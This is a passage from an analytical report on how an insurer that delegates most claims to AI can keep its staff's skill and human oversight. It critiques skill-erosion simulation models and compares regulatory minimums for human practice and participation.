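Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Catching 90% of errors while rejecting 5% of correct cases requires a d′ of 1.28 + 1.65 = 2.93. If the organisation accepts rejecting 20% of correct cases during an outage, the required d′ falls to 2.12. The insurer could lower its required d′ in the same way by sending more claims for a second look, though customers would wait longer.

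The reserve also has to last until help arrives. In Gan and Gan's example, 10% of ability disappears each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To keep its ability at 1 or above throughout, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37. Adjusters settling claims by hand all day would probably keep their skill, so the insurer would need a smaller margin for forgetting, but it would still need a margin for people who leave.

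Their simulations show why such a requirement may be needed. With the best of three checkers, staff and checker together catch 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice, and its staff catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0%. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker at any time would add about 15% to that organisation's costs. These percentages depend on parameters chosen for the simulations, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't predict an insurer's losses.

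### The enrichment paradox model

A more specific case for a quota comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, who report that making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than their baseline. Their model has two linked equations:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human capability, D is the share of work that people delegate, and K is the AI's capability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. People learn at rate α from the work they still do, and forget at rate β as they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). The small constant ε lets people who have no skill left relearn very slowly. As people lose skill, they delegate more, which makes them lose more skill.

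Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They place the threshold near 0.85, where the decline is steepest, though it ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 under different settings. The equations alone have no sudden change at that point, and fully skilled people who delegate nothing remain in a stable state until K reaches 1. The simulated collapse comes earlier because random variation pushes some people into ever greater delegation.

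The 92% is a relative gain on a small number. At K = 0.90, capability was 0.159 in the baseline and 0.305 with 20% practice. People in the simulation started at about 0.80, so they still lost most of their skill. Capability passed 0.5, which Park and colleagues use as a mark of resilience, only with 40% practice. To reach 40%, the insurer would have to move another 3,600 claims a month to unaided adjusters, which would add about 216 mistakes a month. The simulation's time steps also don't correspond to weeks or months.

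The main test of the model used mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. This is weak support for a rule for firms, for several reasons:

- The model's measure of delegation was internet adoption, not use of AI, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of the period.
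- Teenagers learning mathematics are a poor guide to whether experienced adjusters forget how to settle claims.
- Scores differ greatly between countries, so a model can fit them well overall while explaining little about why any country's scores changed.
- The researchers fitted only the first equation and took delegation from the data. The threshold depends on the second equation as well, so the fit didn't test it.

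Park and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't establish cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis. To estimate K for real systems, they divide the AI's score by an expert's on four benchmarks, cap each result at 1 and take the average. The insurer's AI scores 94 against the adjusters' 88, so its K would be 1, above all the suggested thresholds. Even GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.94 on the benchmarks. Nearly every useful system has passed the threshold, so it can't help a firm decide how much practice its staff need.

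Other models give different results. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), the tipping point disappears if people get enough practice while working with AI, and skill can always recover through unaided work. This would favour deciding first over a quota. A model summarised by MIT has a tipping point in a community's general knowledge, which declines when very accurate AI discourages people from learning. Whether a collapse occurs depends largely on each model's assumptions about learning, so the insurer would learn more from experiments on learning than from another simulation.

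### Sahoo's model

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers a simpler equation for an institution's capacity to challenge and change an AI's recommendations:

next year's capacity = this year's × (1 − 0.08 × share delegated − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

The insurer's AI decides 70% of claims alone. Without the disuse term, the insurer keeps 1 − 0.08 × 0.7 = 94.4% of its capacity each year, and 0.944¹⁰ = 56% after ten years. Moving 2,000 claims to people would lower the delegated share to 50% and raise the ten-year figure to 66%. If the disuse term applied every year, only 21% would remain after ten years at 70% delegation. The result depends heavily on whether the insurer's capacity counts as "unused", which is hard to judge when adjusters still settle 400 claims a month by hand.

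The equation has no term for practice or training, so capacity can never rise. Any constant level of delegation above zero eventually reduces capacity to almost nothing, which means the model can't be used to identify a safe AI-free share.

Its calibration is also unreliable. To justify the 9% disuse rate, Sahoo cites a 2009 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues for the claim that complex cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice. That paper is called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Short-term memory holds a few words for seconds, so neither the paper's subject nor the finding in its title is evidence that professionals lose skills over months. Even if the monthly figures were right, they would compound to a loss of about 72–93% a year, not 9%.

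A case study of the US budget has a similar problem. Sahoo puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and at about 86% of all federal spending, but the federal government spent more than $2 trillion that year. When the model is tested with other erosion rates, irreversible loss occurs anywhere from 8 to 50 years away. Every version would be expected to reach this point, because capacity can only fall in the equation, but Sahoo treats the result as a sign of robustness.

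### Rules that set a number

Some organisations may have to keep a minimum level of human participation regardless of their own calculations. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such minimums for democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They suggest no number, but they want each minimum to ensure that people belong to the groups able to settle a decision, and to reflect what the field needs for legitimacy and reversibility. They also recommend assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which is close to what a withdrawal drill tests.

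Rules in other industries set minimum amounts of practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* section requires each operator of a US nuclear power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. The Code's *Pilot qualification* section requires airline pilots to make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, which they may do in an approved simulator.

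Neither rule requires people to work without automation. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to know how often pilots did so. An insurer that recommended unaided practice without recording it would have the same problem.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum for human participation. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. The obligations for this class of high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

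Some US states limit health insurers' use of AI in refusals. In Arizona, a licensed medical professional must make the final decision, according to Becker's *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials*. In Iowa, a law in effect since 1 July 2026 lets AI do the initial review of requests for treatment but not serve as the only basis for refusing one, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

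These laws in effect require a person to decide every refusal they cover, but they allow AI input. Suppose a similar law applied to the insurer, and 700 of the 7,000 automated claims were refusals. Sending those 700 to adjusters with the AI's recommendation attached would raise the AI-free share from 30% to 37% by the most generous count. By the strictest count it would stay at 4%, and staff might get little practice deciding claims without AI.

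### One index or several measures

Directors may want a single score to compare with a threshold. The table shows three measures for the insurer and two invented competitors, and combines them in an index. Each version of the index gives one measure half the weight and the other two a quarter each.

| | Insurer | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free share | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Unaided accuracy | 88 | 76 | 70 |
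| Retained capacity | 35 | 30 | 55 |
| Index with half the weight on AI-free share | 32.8 | **41.5** | 36.3 |
| Index with half the weight on accuracy | **53.8** | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| Index with half the weight on capacity | 40.5 | 41.5 | **47.5** |

Each firm comes first once, although none has changed. The benchmark average used by Park and colleagues is similarly sensitive. GPT-4 averages 0.86, just above their threshold, but a disputed result on one of the four tests would lower that to 0.83, just below the threshold.

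An index also lets a good result on one measure compensate for a bad one on another. In an outage, though, adjusters' accuracy can't make up for a shortage of adjusters. Singh and colleagues find a related problem with treating AI progress as one number. In their model without worker mobility, a more reliable AI gives the firm less reason to maintain its staff's skill, but a more capable one doesn't, because staff replace the AI only when it fails.

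The best argument for an index is that it stops managers from publishing whichever measure looks best that year. The insurer can get the same protection by committing to a short list of measures in advance. If a large withdrawal study showed how much each measure contributed to the loss, researchers could estimate the index's weights instead of choosing them. Until then, the insurer would do better to pair measures by purpose and set a separate threshold for each.

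| Purpose | Measures to pair | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence | AI-free share by type of claim; who drafted and approved the rules | People make every decision on a list that the directors publish |
| Continuity of service | Retained capacity; error rate in the drill | Backlog and errors stay within limits for a chosen length of outage |
| Staff skill | Unaided accuracy of the same people over time; seeded errors caught | A fall too large to be chance leads to more practice |

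Meeting each threshold can require different actions. If the insurer hired another 29 competent adjusters, it could keep its backlog within the limit through a 19-day outage, even if its AI-free share stayed at 4%. But hiring them would not give people more influence over the rules.
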